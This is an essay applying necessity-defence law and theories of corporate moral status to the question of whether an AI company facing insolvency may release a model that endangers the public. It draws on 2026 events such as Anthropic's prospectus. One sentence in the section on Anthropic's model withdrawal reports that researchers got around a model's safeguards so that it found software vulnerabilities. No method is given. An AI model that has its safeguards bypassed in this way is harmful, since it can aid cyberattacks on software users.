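# Can a company's threatened insolvency excuse exposing the public to catastrophic risk?

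## The plea of financial survival and the test it must pass

Companies that develop hazardous technology sometimes defend a dangerous decision by saying that the safer one would have ruined them. This plea has become familiar in the AI industry, where it comes from people who also warn publicly that their products could cause a catastrophe. Lawyers and philosophers call this kind of argument necessity, the defence that someone had to do an otherwise wrongful act to prevent a greater harm. Courts and legislatures worked out the conditions for that defence for shipwrecks, fires and prison escapes, and the same conditions offer a way to judge whether a company's threatened ruin could ever justify exposing strangers to a chance of mass death.

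### What the firms and their staff say

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, by Fortune's count (2026), signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need a way to gain time. But it adds that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text as companies, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee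 Open Letter*.

Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. Axios wrote that no single lab "can afford" to brake alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote in a comment beneath it that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". The difference matters because a firm that would fail if it stopped has at least the beginnings of a claim of necessity, while a firm that is merely unwilling to stop has none.

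Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, contains both the plea and a warning of the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells.

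The signatories offered competitive pressure as a reason for governments to act. They did not write that it justifies endangering the public. But a firm that releases a model it believes to be dangerous, and explains the release by pointing to its rivals, is assuming that competitive pressure does justify it, even if nobody says so.

A firm that pleads financial survival also cannot always claim that company law leaves it no choice. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. Directors of such a company have legal room to put safety ahead of some profit, so they need to face something worse than a bad year to plead that they had to go on.

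A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. Insolvency may end in a rescue, a sale of the business, or dissolution, which ends the company's legal existence. A dissolved company has no assets, debts or employees. In every case the shareholders have limited liability, meaning that they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to cover the company's remaining debts.

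Limited liability caps what investors lose if the firm fails, but it also caps what the victims of an accident could recover from the firm and its owners. Insurance might not cover the rest. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the insurance industry as a whole, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A firm in this position therefore has to justify the release without relying on a promise to pay for whatever damage it does.

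### The balance of harms

The defence of necessity is easy to accept in ordinary cases. *Justification*, Morawetz's encyclopedia article on the defence, gives the examples of a driver who runs a stop light because the passenger is in a medical emergency and a hiker caught in an ice storm who breaks into an empty house. Both break a rule because keeping it would do more harm. The balance of harms is the part of the defence that compares the harm averted with the harm caused or risked. The person must also have had no reasonable alternative and must not have culpably created the emergency. I assume from here on that the firm meets these two conditions.

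The best-known American formulation is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. Under this section, conduct that a person "believes to be necessary to avoid a harm or evil" to themselves or someone else is justifiable if the harm avoided "is greater than that sought to be prevented by the law" that makes the conduct a crime. The defence is unavailable where other law already deals with the specific situation or where the legislature plainly meant to exclude it.

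*Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater. A chief executive's sincere belief that the company's survival matters more than a remote danger to the public therefore does not decide the question.

According to the same textbook, the Code does not confine the defence to physical harm, so a person could in principle use it to prevent economic harm to himself or others. The plea of financial survival depends on this point. It allows lost capital and lost wages to be counted, but showing that they outweigh the harm done is much harder. Morawetz, who agrees that a threat to property can be enough to raise the defence, gives the case of a captain whose ship is sinking and who saves a cargo of valuable paintings while the passengers drown. No court would accept that the captain chose the lesser evil, however much the paintings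 were worth.

A defendant could seldom rely on section 3.02 as it stands. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most US states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the states which did enact one restricted it. Scholars constantly discuss the Code's version, but Hoffheimer calls it bad law almost everywhere. *General Rules*, a textbook account of the American defence, counts 44 jurisdictions that recognise necessity in some form. The two findings are compatible because judges can recognise a defence that no legislature has enacted.

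The restrictions mostly concern how urgent the harm must be and how far the reasons for breaking the law must outweigh the reasons for obeying it. Hawaii's version, *Choice of evils*, follows the Code closely but requires the harm to be "imminent", a condition the Code's drafters had dropped. This requirement can decide a case. *General Rules* describes a Massachusetts prosecution of a man who gave clean needles to drug users to slow the spread of AIDS. The state's highest court refused to let the jury consider necessity because the harm was not imminent in any particular exchange of needles. A company with enough money to last a year might well lose on the same ground. Losing on timing would leave open whether the company's loss weighs enough, so this section assumes that the emergency is also urgent. New York's statute, which Morawetz quotes, sets a higher margin. It requires the need to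 avoid the injury to "clearly" outweigh the need to avoid what the law forbids, by ordinary standards of intelligence and morality.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code also requires the interest protected to outweigh the interest harmed by more than a small margin. It applies to someone who faces a present danger to "life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest" and has no other way of averting it. That person does not act unlawfully if, when the conflicting interests are weighed, "the protected interest substantially outweighs the one interfered with". Even then, the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger, so a court has some room to refuse the defence for reasons other than the weighing.

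Property is also on the German list, so a financial loss can count there too. The two sections differ in how far the harm avoided must outweigh the harm risked. If the company's ruin and the danger to the public were equally bad, the company would lose under both. If its ruin were slightly worse, the wording of section 3.02 would favour the company, but the wording of section 34 would not.

Section 34 also states more explicitly what a court must weigh: the interests affected and "the degree of the danger facing them". The court therefore considers how important each interest is and how badly each is threatened. Most of the difficulty in the subject arises because these two considerations conflict when a company pleads insolvency. Life ranks above money, but the company's ruin may be almost certain while the deaths it risks causing are very unlikely.

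Some writers doubt that anyone can do the weighing in a principled way. Morawetz reports the objection of the legal theorist Alan Brudner, who thinks the defence rests on a crude utilitarianism and denies that there is an objective measure of how bad an act's consequences are. When a starving man steals bread, a court could weigh his life against the baker's few coins, or it could also count the effect on everyone's respect for the law if hunger becomes a licence to steal, which makes the answer less obvious. A company's plea is ambiguous in the same way, because one can weigh one firm's ruin against the danger of one release, or weigh a rule that lets every firm facing ruin do the same. The objection is a good one against anybody who expects a precise result, but it has much less force against comparisons as lopsided as the paintings and the passengers. We can tell whether the company's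 case is that lopsided only by examining what is on each side.

### Imposing a risk

In the standard examples of necessity, the person is certain to cause harm, as the hiker does by breaking into the house. An AI company that releases a dangerous model instead creates a risk of harm that will most likely never occur. One might question whether necessity applies to creating a risk.

The law can excuse a person for endangering some people to save others, as an illustration in the Indian Penal Code of 1860 shows. The captain of a steam vessel suddenly finds, through no fault of his own, that he cannot stop in time. If he holds his course, he will certainly run down a boat with 20 or 30 passengers aboard. If he turns, he risks running down a second boat with only two people aboard, which he "might possibly clear". He commits no offence by turning, even if he hits the second boat, provided that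 he did not mean to hit it, that he acted in good faith to save the passengers in the first, and that the danger to them was grave enough to excuse the risk. *The General Exception of Necessity under the Singapore Penal Code* (1990) reprints the passage from Singapore's identical section and traces the penal codes of Singapore and Malaysia back to the Indian one. India has since replaced its code, but the new one keeps the illustration.

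Lawyers in these countries disagree about how much further the section goes. It protects a person who knows that an act is likely to cause harm but acts "without any criminal intention" to cause it. On a narrow reading, this excludes anyone who causes harm on purpose. An Indian court took this view in 1967, in the case of villagers who had cut a channel through a public road to drain their flooded fields. The judge held that the villagers had set out to dig up the road, so damage to it was more than just likely. *The General Exception of Necessity under the Singapore Penal Code* argues for a wider reading and points to the code's other illustration, in which a man pulls down houses to stop a great fire from spreading. He plainly intends the damage, but the code acquits him if the danger was serious enough.

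The dispute hardly matters for a company that releases a risky product, because on either reading the section applies to people who merely risk others' safety, and on the narrow reading it applies to no one else. This rules out both the company's objection that the test was designed for a different kind of conduct and its critics' claim that necessity never covers risking strangers' lives.

According to *General Rules*, American courts weigh the harm that was reasonably foreseeable when the person acted and disregard how things turned out. By the same reasoning, whether a dangerous model causes an accident does not show whether the company was right to release it.

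### Justification and excuse

Philosophers and many lawyers use "excuse" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and they distinguish it from justification. A justification shows that an act was permissible, all things considered, while an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but shows that the person who did it deserves less blame or none. Morawetz writes that necessity usually counts as a justification, while duress, the defence of someone who gives in to a threat that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, counts as an excuse. Under the German code, a person covered by section 34 does not act unlawfully, whereas a person covered by the next section, on excusing necessity, acts unlawfully but "without guilt". Those who assist a justified act also do nothing wrong, but an excuse covers only the person who has it. If insolvency justified releasing a dangerous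 model, it would clear the chief executive, the engineers who trained the model and the investors who paid for it. If it only excused the chief executive, the others would need excuses of their own, and outsiders would still have good reason to stop the release.

### An example firm

A hypothetical case with fixed numbers makes the weighing easier to follow. An AI company with 5,000 staff and $100 billion of investors' money has finished its next model and must decide whether to release it. If it withholds the model, it will fail within a year with no rescue or buyer, the investors will lose the whole $100 billion, and all 5,000 staff will lose their jobs. If it releases the model, it will survive but add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people, roughly the population of Sweden.

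The risk a firm adds is only the difference its own conduct makes to the total danger, leaving aside for now the reply that a rival would release something just as dangerous anyway.

The sum of money is realistic. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then. But it still had $131 billion of that and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it was far from the example firm's predicament. Its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at about $800 billion, suggest how such a company could end up in that predicament if its customers left. A real firm would therefore have to prove the predicament that the example assumes.

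It also makes a generous assumption about the danger, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that spares more than 99% of the world's population. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That figure is for AI as a whole and does not transfer to a single release, but the assumed risk is mild by comparison.

The firm has a harder case to make than the captain. He accepts a possible danger to two people to avert a certain danger to twenty or thirty, while the firm would endanger a vast number of lives to save money and jobs. The odds are in the firm's favour, because in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it releases the model, nobody dies, and everyone keeps their job.

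Whether the odds are enough depends on several questions, which should be taken in order. The first is whether the losses are of the right kind, since it is not obvious that the end of a company is bad for anyone other than the people who worked for it, lent to it or owned it. The second is how large those people's losses are, which may be smaller than the headline figures if a laid-off engineer finds another job in a month. The third is how large the risk is, measured in terms that can be compared with dollars and jobs. The last is whether anyone is entitled to make the trade, even if the benefits are larger than the harm. Morawetz describes a healthy man whose organs would save eight dying patients. Necessity would not permit a surgeon to kidnap him and take his organs, even though more people would live.

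## Does the end of a company count as a harm in its own right?

If the example firm withholds its model, its investors lose $100 billion and 5,000 people lose their jobs. A chief executive who pleads for the company's survival often seems to count the loss of the company itself as a further loss. People speak of corporate death and of saving a company, as if a dissolution had a victim besides the employees and investors.

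The end of a company would be a harm in its own right only if the company had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for its own sake and people could owe it things. A bicycle has no moral status, so someone who wrecks another person's bicycle wrongs only the owner.

### Companies as agents

The best reason to think that a company differs from an object such as a bicycle comes from the philosophy of group agency. A group agent is an agent made up of other agents, such as a company, a state or a club, and it has beliefs, aims and intentions that fit together well enough to guide what it does. In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins describes two usual arguments for the idea, neither of which requires a company to have an immaterial mind. Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever plays the right part in a system, so a company believes something if its committees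 and chains of command hold that information and use it to guide the company's actions. Interpretivists hold that a company has beliefs and aims if outsiders can explain and predict what it does by attributing them to it, as they can with a bank that wants profit.

These need not be only the members' beliefs, because a group's procedures can commit it to something that most of its members reject. Suppose the example firm has three directors and a policy of releasing a model only if the firm would otherwise fail and the danger is small. The first director believes both conditions are met. The second believes the firm would fail but thinks the danger is large. The third thinks the danger is small but expects the firm to survive anyway. If the board votes on each condition separately, it finds that both are met, each by two votes to one. Its policy then commits it to the release, although two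 of the three directors would say no if asked for their own opinion.

If companies decide things in this sense, perhaps they can also be to blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), hold that an agent is fit for blame if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and has control over which it takes. They think companies can meet all three conditions. But many philosophers fear that if companies are moral agents, they may have moral rights too. Amy Sepinwall, of the University of Pennsylvania, describes how this conflicts with another fear, that if companies are not moral agents, nobody can blame them for their wrongs. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote* argues that a company that met Pettit's conditions for responsibility ought to have a vote.

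Some theorists avoid the difficulty by denying that group agents exist. They think a company is just an association of individuals or a bundle of contracts. If they are right, the end of a company is a harm only insofar as it harms people.

### Silver's five tests

Most of those who do believe in group agents say that companies have duties to us but no claims on us. In *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, Silver (2019) argues that their view commits them to accepting such claims, because a company with the mental capacities they describe would have moral status under each of five accounts of what gives a thing that status.

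The easiest test for a company to pass comes from environmental ethics. The philosopher Paul Taylor held that anything with a good of its own deserves some respect, including plants and microscopic organisms. Companies can do well or badly, and Silver adds that what is good for a company can differ from what is good for anyone connected with it, because an investment might pay off only after every present shareholder, employee and customer has gone. The example firm passes, since dissolution would frustrate all its aims. But a rhododendron also passes, and Silver agrees that nobody has to respect its ends as much as a relative's.

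Kant's test is much stricter, since he held that people have their special worth because they can reason about what to do and set their own ends. Silver argues that anyone who says a company acts for reasons has more or less said that it reasons, since otherwise it would be a miracle that its actions kept matching its reasons. The example firm's board did this kind of reasoning when it weighed survival against danger. Kantian worth does not come in small amounts, so if the firm passed this test, it would have a lot of it. Collins notes that philosophers have mostly taken this result as a reason to doubt Kant's account rather than to give companies rights.

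On Agnieszka Jaworska's account, full moral status depends on the capacity to care, which she describes as a bundle of emotions: joy when the thing one cares about does well, fear when it is in danger, and grief when it is gone. Silver grants that companies do not seem to feel these emotions, but he replies that emotions matter because they organise a mind around what is important to it, and that settled judgements of value could do the same. Since companies hire and invest according to their values, he concludes that they qualify for full moral status on this account. This very generous verdict rests on a weak step, because Silver reaches it by removing the feelings that Jaworska made part of caring.

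The remaining two tests, sentience and conscious experience, are the ones sceptics usually have in mind. Sentience is the capacity for pleasure and pain, and Silver suggests that companies have states that play a similar role. For example, they lay off staff after losses, and after winning an award they buy champagne and put the plaque in the lobby. A functionalist cannot easily dismiss this, though Silver admits that it would be hard to demonstrate fully. For conscious experience, his main argument is that we cannot rule it out. We credit other people with experiences because they resemble us. Since companies do not, we might well miss any experiences they had, and we would then be wronging a whole class of beings every day.

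This last argument is a problem for a company that pleads insolvency, because anyone who takes care to avoid a harm that may not exist has even more reason to avoid endangering the public, who can certainly die.

Silver also concedes that the rights that come with moral status depend on what a thing is and what it values, and that companies do not seem to value being alive for its own sake. They do not dread death, and many would accept a takeover and break-up at the right price. They may instead have claims to the security of their assets or to the chance to return profits to shareholders, which the law already protects. So even Silver's argument gives the example firm little basis for objecting to its dissolution.

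Vaidya (2025), in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, rejects Silver's appeal to sentience but still thinks companies have moral standing, because they are intelligent systems with preferences. On that view, the example firm's preference for survival would have some moral weight, though how much is a separate question.

### The case against

Kendy Hess agrees with Silver that companies are moral agents. But in *If You Tickle Us* (2013), she denies that this makes them persons with the rights of persons, because they are not vulnerable in the way people are. She argues that rights protect people from things that hurt, and that without "the possibility of hunger, humiliation, and hatred" it would not really matter whether anyone respected a person's property or listened to what they had to say. A company can want money and work to get it, but it does not go hungry when it fails.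 People would suffer a great deal during the example firm's last year, but on Hess's account the firm itself would not.

List and Pettit reach much the same position with less argument. In an endnote they adopt the working assumption that group persons lack whatever makes human beings distinctively valuable, such as the right kind of sentience. They also endorse normative individualism, the principle that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient beings. Smith (2018), in *The Curious Case of Ronald McDonald’s Claim to Rights*, finds their defence of this principle inadequate and asks why only felt benefits should count. *The Economist*, which List and Pettit use as an example, supports penal reform and opposes capital punishment, and anyone can check how well it is doing by those aims. Smith also rejects the idea that people may decide what rights companies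 have because they created companies for their own benefit. People might one day create aware robots for their own benefit, but that would not entitle them to decide what rights the robots have.

Smith is right that a working assumption is not an argument. But Smith does not think companies have the same rights as people either, and attributes this to the different roles that people and companies play towards one another.

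*The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (1995) defends a stricter thesis, moral individualism, on which only individual humans can have rights and duties. It allows that social science might do best to treat organisations as persons, but argues that they should still not count as members of the moral community. Schwartzman and Walt (2017), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, agree that facts about agency cannot settle the question. They argue that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status, which only a moral theory can determine. If so, a firm's ability to make decisions does not by itself make its end a harm. This does not prove the sceptics right, since a moral theory could in principle grant moral status to groups.

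*Zombies Incorporated* replies to Silver by likening companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function like people but experience nothing. In one case, a president must settle a pay dispute in which the workers and the companies stand to gain equal amounts of desire satisfaction and nothing else is at stake. The president should obviously side with the workers. In another, a coal company and a motorist each pollute more than their share and spread falsehoods about the climate. Even if both did the same damage, the state could reasonably shut the company down or split it up, whereas killing or mutilating the motorist would be monstrous. Silver can answer that companies simply value different things, but in these cases the companies fare worse than the people, not just differently. Someone convinced that companies have moral status may say that this begs the question, but the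 judgement about the motorist seems much more secure than any theory of corporate minds.

### Promises, gratitude and Standard Oil

It is difficult to deny outright that companies have moral status, because people seem to owe organisations some things. Lovett and Riedener (2021) start from this puzzle in *Group Agents and Moral Status*. If you promise the University of Oxford that you will set up a graduate programme and then do nothing, you seem to wrong the university. If an orphanage gave you a happy childhood and later runs out of money, you seem to owe it some help. Yet it would be absurd for Goldman Sachs to demand a vote, or for Standard Oil's lawyer to argue that courts should not dissolve the company for its business acumen because they would not end a human being's existence for that reason.

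The obvious explanations of these obligations fail. You would still be bound by your promise to Oxford if everyone who works there left, so you don't owe it only to them. You also couldn't settle your debt to the orphanage just by buying flowers for the staff. If you owed these things to the organisation itself, because it is a rational agent or has a welfare, then dissolving Standard Oil ought to be a grave wrong as well, since nothing damages an agent's agency more than ending it.

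Lovett and Riedener call their solution the Group Interest View. They think organisations are not conscious, have no welfare, and so have no claims on anybody, but that people have an interest in taking part in successful group agency. For example, people may want to run a good restaurant together, which is more than wanting good food and company. On their view, when you break your promise to Oxford, you damage something its present members are doing together, and those members, rather than Oxford itself, have a claim against you.

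An interest gives rise to a claim only if it is much weightier than the legitimate interests on the other side. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in the survival of his grand project, Standard Oil, but it gave rise to no claim because his competitors' interest in not being forced out by underhand means and his customers' interest in fair prices outweighed it. Lovett and Riedener still think it is wrong to break up a company, such as Nike, for little reason.

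The example firm's staff have this interest too, and building an advanced AI model is about as ambitious as joint projects get. Many of them would therefore lose more than their wages if the firm dissolved. An engineer who works on the project unwillingly would not have this further loss, because Lovett and Riedener hold that participation is good only for those who endorse it. But the safety of ten million strangers can outweigh the engineers' interest in their company if the price of oil could help to outweigh Rockefeller's interest in his.

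Collins thinks that groups have a few fundamental rights, meaning rights whose justification does not rest on the rights or interests of anything else. She argues that a complex machine could satisfy List and Pettit's three conditions and still not be a fit target for blame, because it cannot feel remorse. Since she thinks companies can be blameworthy, she concludes that they must have a capacity for feeling, which she locates in their members. When her university falls in the international rankings, she may feel humiliated as a member of staff, even if she doesn't care as a private person. The feeling occurs in her, but the attitudes that make it humiliation come from the university's point of view, so she attributes the whole emotion to the university. The university may then have a right not to be gratuitously humiliated.

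By the same reasoning, when the example firm's managers feel dread on its behalf, some of that dread might be the firm's own. It would be wrong to cause it without good reason, but protecting the public is a good reason. Collins also limits these rights. Companies do not normally feel hunger, because hunger is not part of anybody's role, and having emotions does not give them human dignity or equal moral worth. She finds it plausible that individuals' rights always matter more than those of groups. In any case, a right against gratuitous humiliation is much narrower than a right to life.

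### How much a corporate death could weigh

Silver's argument about caring supports one of the views most generous to companies. If it succeeds, the example firm has full moral status, and its death is as bad as one person's. But the release endangers ten million people, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that many deaths is far worse than one death.

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott located value in the whole living system and ranked its parts by what they contribute to it. Silver suggests that, on this ecological view, properly regulated companies might deserve as much consideration as humans or more. A company that endangers ten million people to stay in business has a weak claim to such consideration.

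It is hard to believe that the end of a company is even as bad as the death of one person. We can isolate the harm to the company itself by considering a case where nobody else would lose anything by its end. Suppose there is a fire at a company whose staff all have equally good jobs waiting for them and whose investors and creditors are fully insured. A cleaner is trapped on one floor, and on another is the equipment without which the company will have to dissolve. The firefighters have time to reach only one of them. Nobody would find it difficult to choose the cleaner, and I doubt that many would change their minds if the choice meant the end of ten such companies.

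Ordinary business practice supports the same conclusion. Owners wind up healthy companies because they want to retire, and a company can cease to exist in a merger that its shareholders welcome. If dissolution were anything like a death, owners and shareholders would need an extraordinary justification for it, but nobody asks them for one. At most, the end of a company might be a reason not to dissolve it on a whim, or might break a tie between otherwise equally good options, but it could not matter nearly as much as one human life.

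### What dissolution ends

Ramirez (2005), in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, proposed a Corporate Death Penalty Act, under which a company would face dissolution after three serious violations. A trustee, instructed "not to shutter factories or toss employees overboard", would sell the assets for the highest possible price, so factories and jobs would generally pass to a buyer intact. Ramirez writes that the business "could arise anew" (quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter, *Time to Kill a Few Corporations to Deter the Rest*). Creditors would be paid first, and shareholders would receive what was left after the trustee's and lawyers' fees. If dissolution would harm the public, the trustee could instead remove the directors and officers and leave the company in existence.

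Not everyone shares this confidence. In 2003, California legislators considered a similar bill, the Corporate Three Strikes Act (Reclaim Democracy, *Draft language introduced in California*, 2003). Ramirez reports that it failed on a 6–6 vote in a state senate committee. Senator Debra Bowen, who voted against it, said that no one could dissolve a corporation and still protect investors and jobs, although the bill told courts to do both. An opinion piece in Salon (2026) renewed the call for a corporate death penalty and dismissed concern for innocent employees as a favorite excuse of "corporate shills". The two sides disagree about what would happen to employees and investors, but Bowen's objection and Ramirez's list of harms both leave out the end of the company itself.

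Ramirez's argument works best for a profitable offender whose business somebody wants to buy. The example firm has no buyer, so much less of it would survive. But this difference matters because of what happens to people and their work. A company is just as dissolved if its laboratories and teams move to a new owner as it is if the teams scatter. A company can also remain on the official register long after its last employee has left, which does nothing for its former staff. Even a firm believer in group agents might say that the agent is the decision-making structure, which could carry on as a division of the buyer, so dissolution would not necessarily end the group agent.

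### Counting the loss twice

If a $100 billion company is destroyed, the total loss is $100 billion, because the company's worth to its investors is what they lose. A memo to the example firm's board would count that loss twice if it listed the company's destruction and the investors' loss separately and arrived at $200 billion. This mistake is harder to spot when the losses have no price. On the Group Interest View, "the company's mission dies" and "the staff lose a project they believed in" describe a single misfortune suffered by the staff, though they sound like two.

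Collins discusses a version of this objection to her own theory. If an employee feels a pang of humiliation while speaking for a university, it might seem wrong to count it for both the employee and the university. She agrees that there is only one feeling, but answers that it belongs to the university, as does any right based on it. Even if her answer works, it doesn't justify counting the same dread once for the firm and again for its managers. A manager who also dreads the closure privately has a second feeling, which counts as the manager's own.

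Hess complains that people too often treat a company and its members as the same thing. People who count a loss twice do this when they list a harm to the company separately but count its members' losses as that harm. A harm to the company should be counted separately only if it harms nobody else, such as the loss of Silver's investment that would have paid off after everyone had left.

Adding up people's losses requires the same care. An engineer who owns shares in the example firm loses both a job and some savings, but the savings are already counted in the $100 billion.

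## What workers, investors and others lose when a firm fails

A company's failure harms its staff, its investors and sometimes its customers and suppliers. How much those harms should count depends partly on how likely they are.

### Slower growth and insolvency

A firm that withholds a model loses sales. Its growth slows and its shares may fall, but it is solvent as long as it can pay its staff, suppliers and lenders on time.

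A firm that might fail can count only the part of the loss that holding back would cause. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing if it releases its model and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Holding back adds 20 percentage points to the risk, so if failure would cost investors $100 billion, the expected loss from holding back is $20 billion. The example firm's chance of failing goes from zero to 100% if it holds back, which is the assumption most favourable to its plea.

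Headline losses are a poor guide to whether a company is in danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses on record. But $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, loans the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and the accounts record that increase as a loss. The operating loss was only $693 million, and the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

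Promises to spend money later are more dangerous. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes a thriving business with a $441 billion "asterisk" for its commitments, and Mowshowitz's figure for computing power alone is nearly twice as high. Either sum is more than three times the cash Anthropic had on hand. A firm that signs contracts expecting very fast growth can become insolvent just by growing more slowly, so an AI company may be less able than most to survive a disappointing year. Judging its plea would require knowing when the payments fall due and whether it could resell computing power it no longer needs.

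The losses also depend on whether the company could sell more shares. Atkinson (2024), in *Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct*, models a company that has to raise money to pay a fine. Borrowing adds to its debts and makes it more likely to fail. Issuing new shares leaves the existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company but does not increase the risk of failure. The same reasoning applies to a company that has to replace revenue from a model it withheld. If anyone would still buy its shares, its owners can take the loss and its staff can keep their jobs.

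In the model, prosecutors who go easy on fragile companies also give companies a reason to borrow too much and become fragile. Accepting financial weakness as a reason to let a firm take risks with the public gives other firms the same incentive.

### How well outsiders judge the threat

American officials regularly hear pleas of this kind, because most federal agencies that fine companies have policies that allow a smaller fine if the full one would do too much collateral damage. *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* (Atkinson, 2023) examined sentencing data on 1,911 businesses convicted of federal crimes between 2002 and 2020. Courts reduced the fine for inability to pay in 54.2% of cases where the firm was in financial distress, but also in 20.5% of cases where it was solvent and operating.

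Reducing a solvent firm's fine is not necessarily a mistake, since the full fine might have ruined it. Atkinson therefore studied six cases in detail. In one, Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips, pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2005. The minimum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $268 million, but the Department of Justice agreed to $185 million, payable over five years without interest, partly on the ground that a larger sum would have endangered the company. Hynix had $1.66 billion of debts due within a year and only about $900 million in cash and short-term investments. But it had $7.8 billion of assets against $3.7 billion of liabilities, and it made an operating profit of $310 million in the first quarter of that year. Atkinson sees no reason why it could not have borrowed the difference.

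Of the six companies, only Olympic Pipeline, whose pipeline explosion killed three children, seems to have faced imminent insolvency. Six cases are too few to show how often officials misjudge this risk, and the firms in the larger sample were mostly small. Still, if officials with access to a company's accounts can mistake a shortage of cash for a threat to its existence, a board's claim that the company faces ruin deserves some scepticism.

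Prosecutors have had a similar fear about criminal convictions since the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, and the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. About 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*.

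Andersen's fate was unusual. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Markoff's draft, as reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, covered 51 convicted companies. Of these, 36 were still in business and listed on the same exchange, 11 had merged or found a buyer on good terms, and four had failed for reasons unrelated to the conviction.

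Selection may explain some of this. Prosecutors often offered settlements to companies they thought a conviction would destroy, so the most vulnerable ones may be missing from the 51. Andersen was also missing because it was a partnership with no public shares. Markoff's own explanation is that a conviction endangers a company only when it threatens the core business, as it does for an auditor that can no longer audit. An AI company that withholds its newest model is in a less extreme position because it can still sell the older ones.

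### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model discover software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations that the government had approved.

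During the withdrawal, Fortune (2026) reported warnings that foreign customers might move towards products from their own countries and that the dispute could lower Anthropic's future share price. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

The revenue figures show little sign of a crisis. At the start of June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports a preliminary result of more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter. However, the withdrawal affected only the last 19 days of the second quarter, and Webull's *Anthropic's IPO* cites a Financial Times report that revenue growth slowed in June.

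Growth was also much slower in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to stronger competition, customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's other models, and problems with how Fable retained data. He also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. With so many possible causes, nobody can tell from the revenue figures how much the withdrawal cost.

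FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimates the cost another way, by comparing one forecaster's predictions before and during the withdrawal. The central forecast of Anthropic's market value 90 days after flotation rose slightly, to about $1.1 trillion, for unrelated reasons. The pessimistic forecast, which the forecaster gave a one in ten chance of proving too high, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The estimated chance of a flotation before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. Once the government lifted the order, the forecaster reversed between half and three-quarters of these reductions. This is one person's judgement, but it shows how a pause can make a disaster more likely while barely changing the expected outcome.

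Anthropic set the price of its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the forecaster had expected. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

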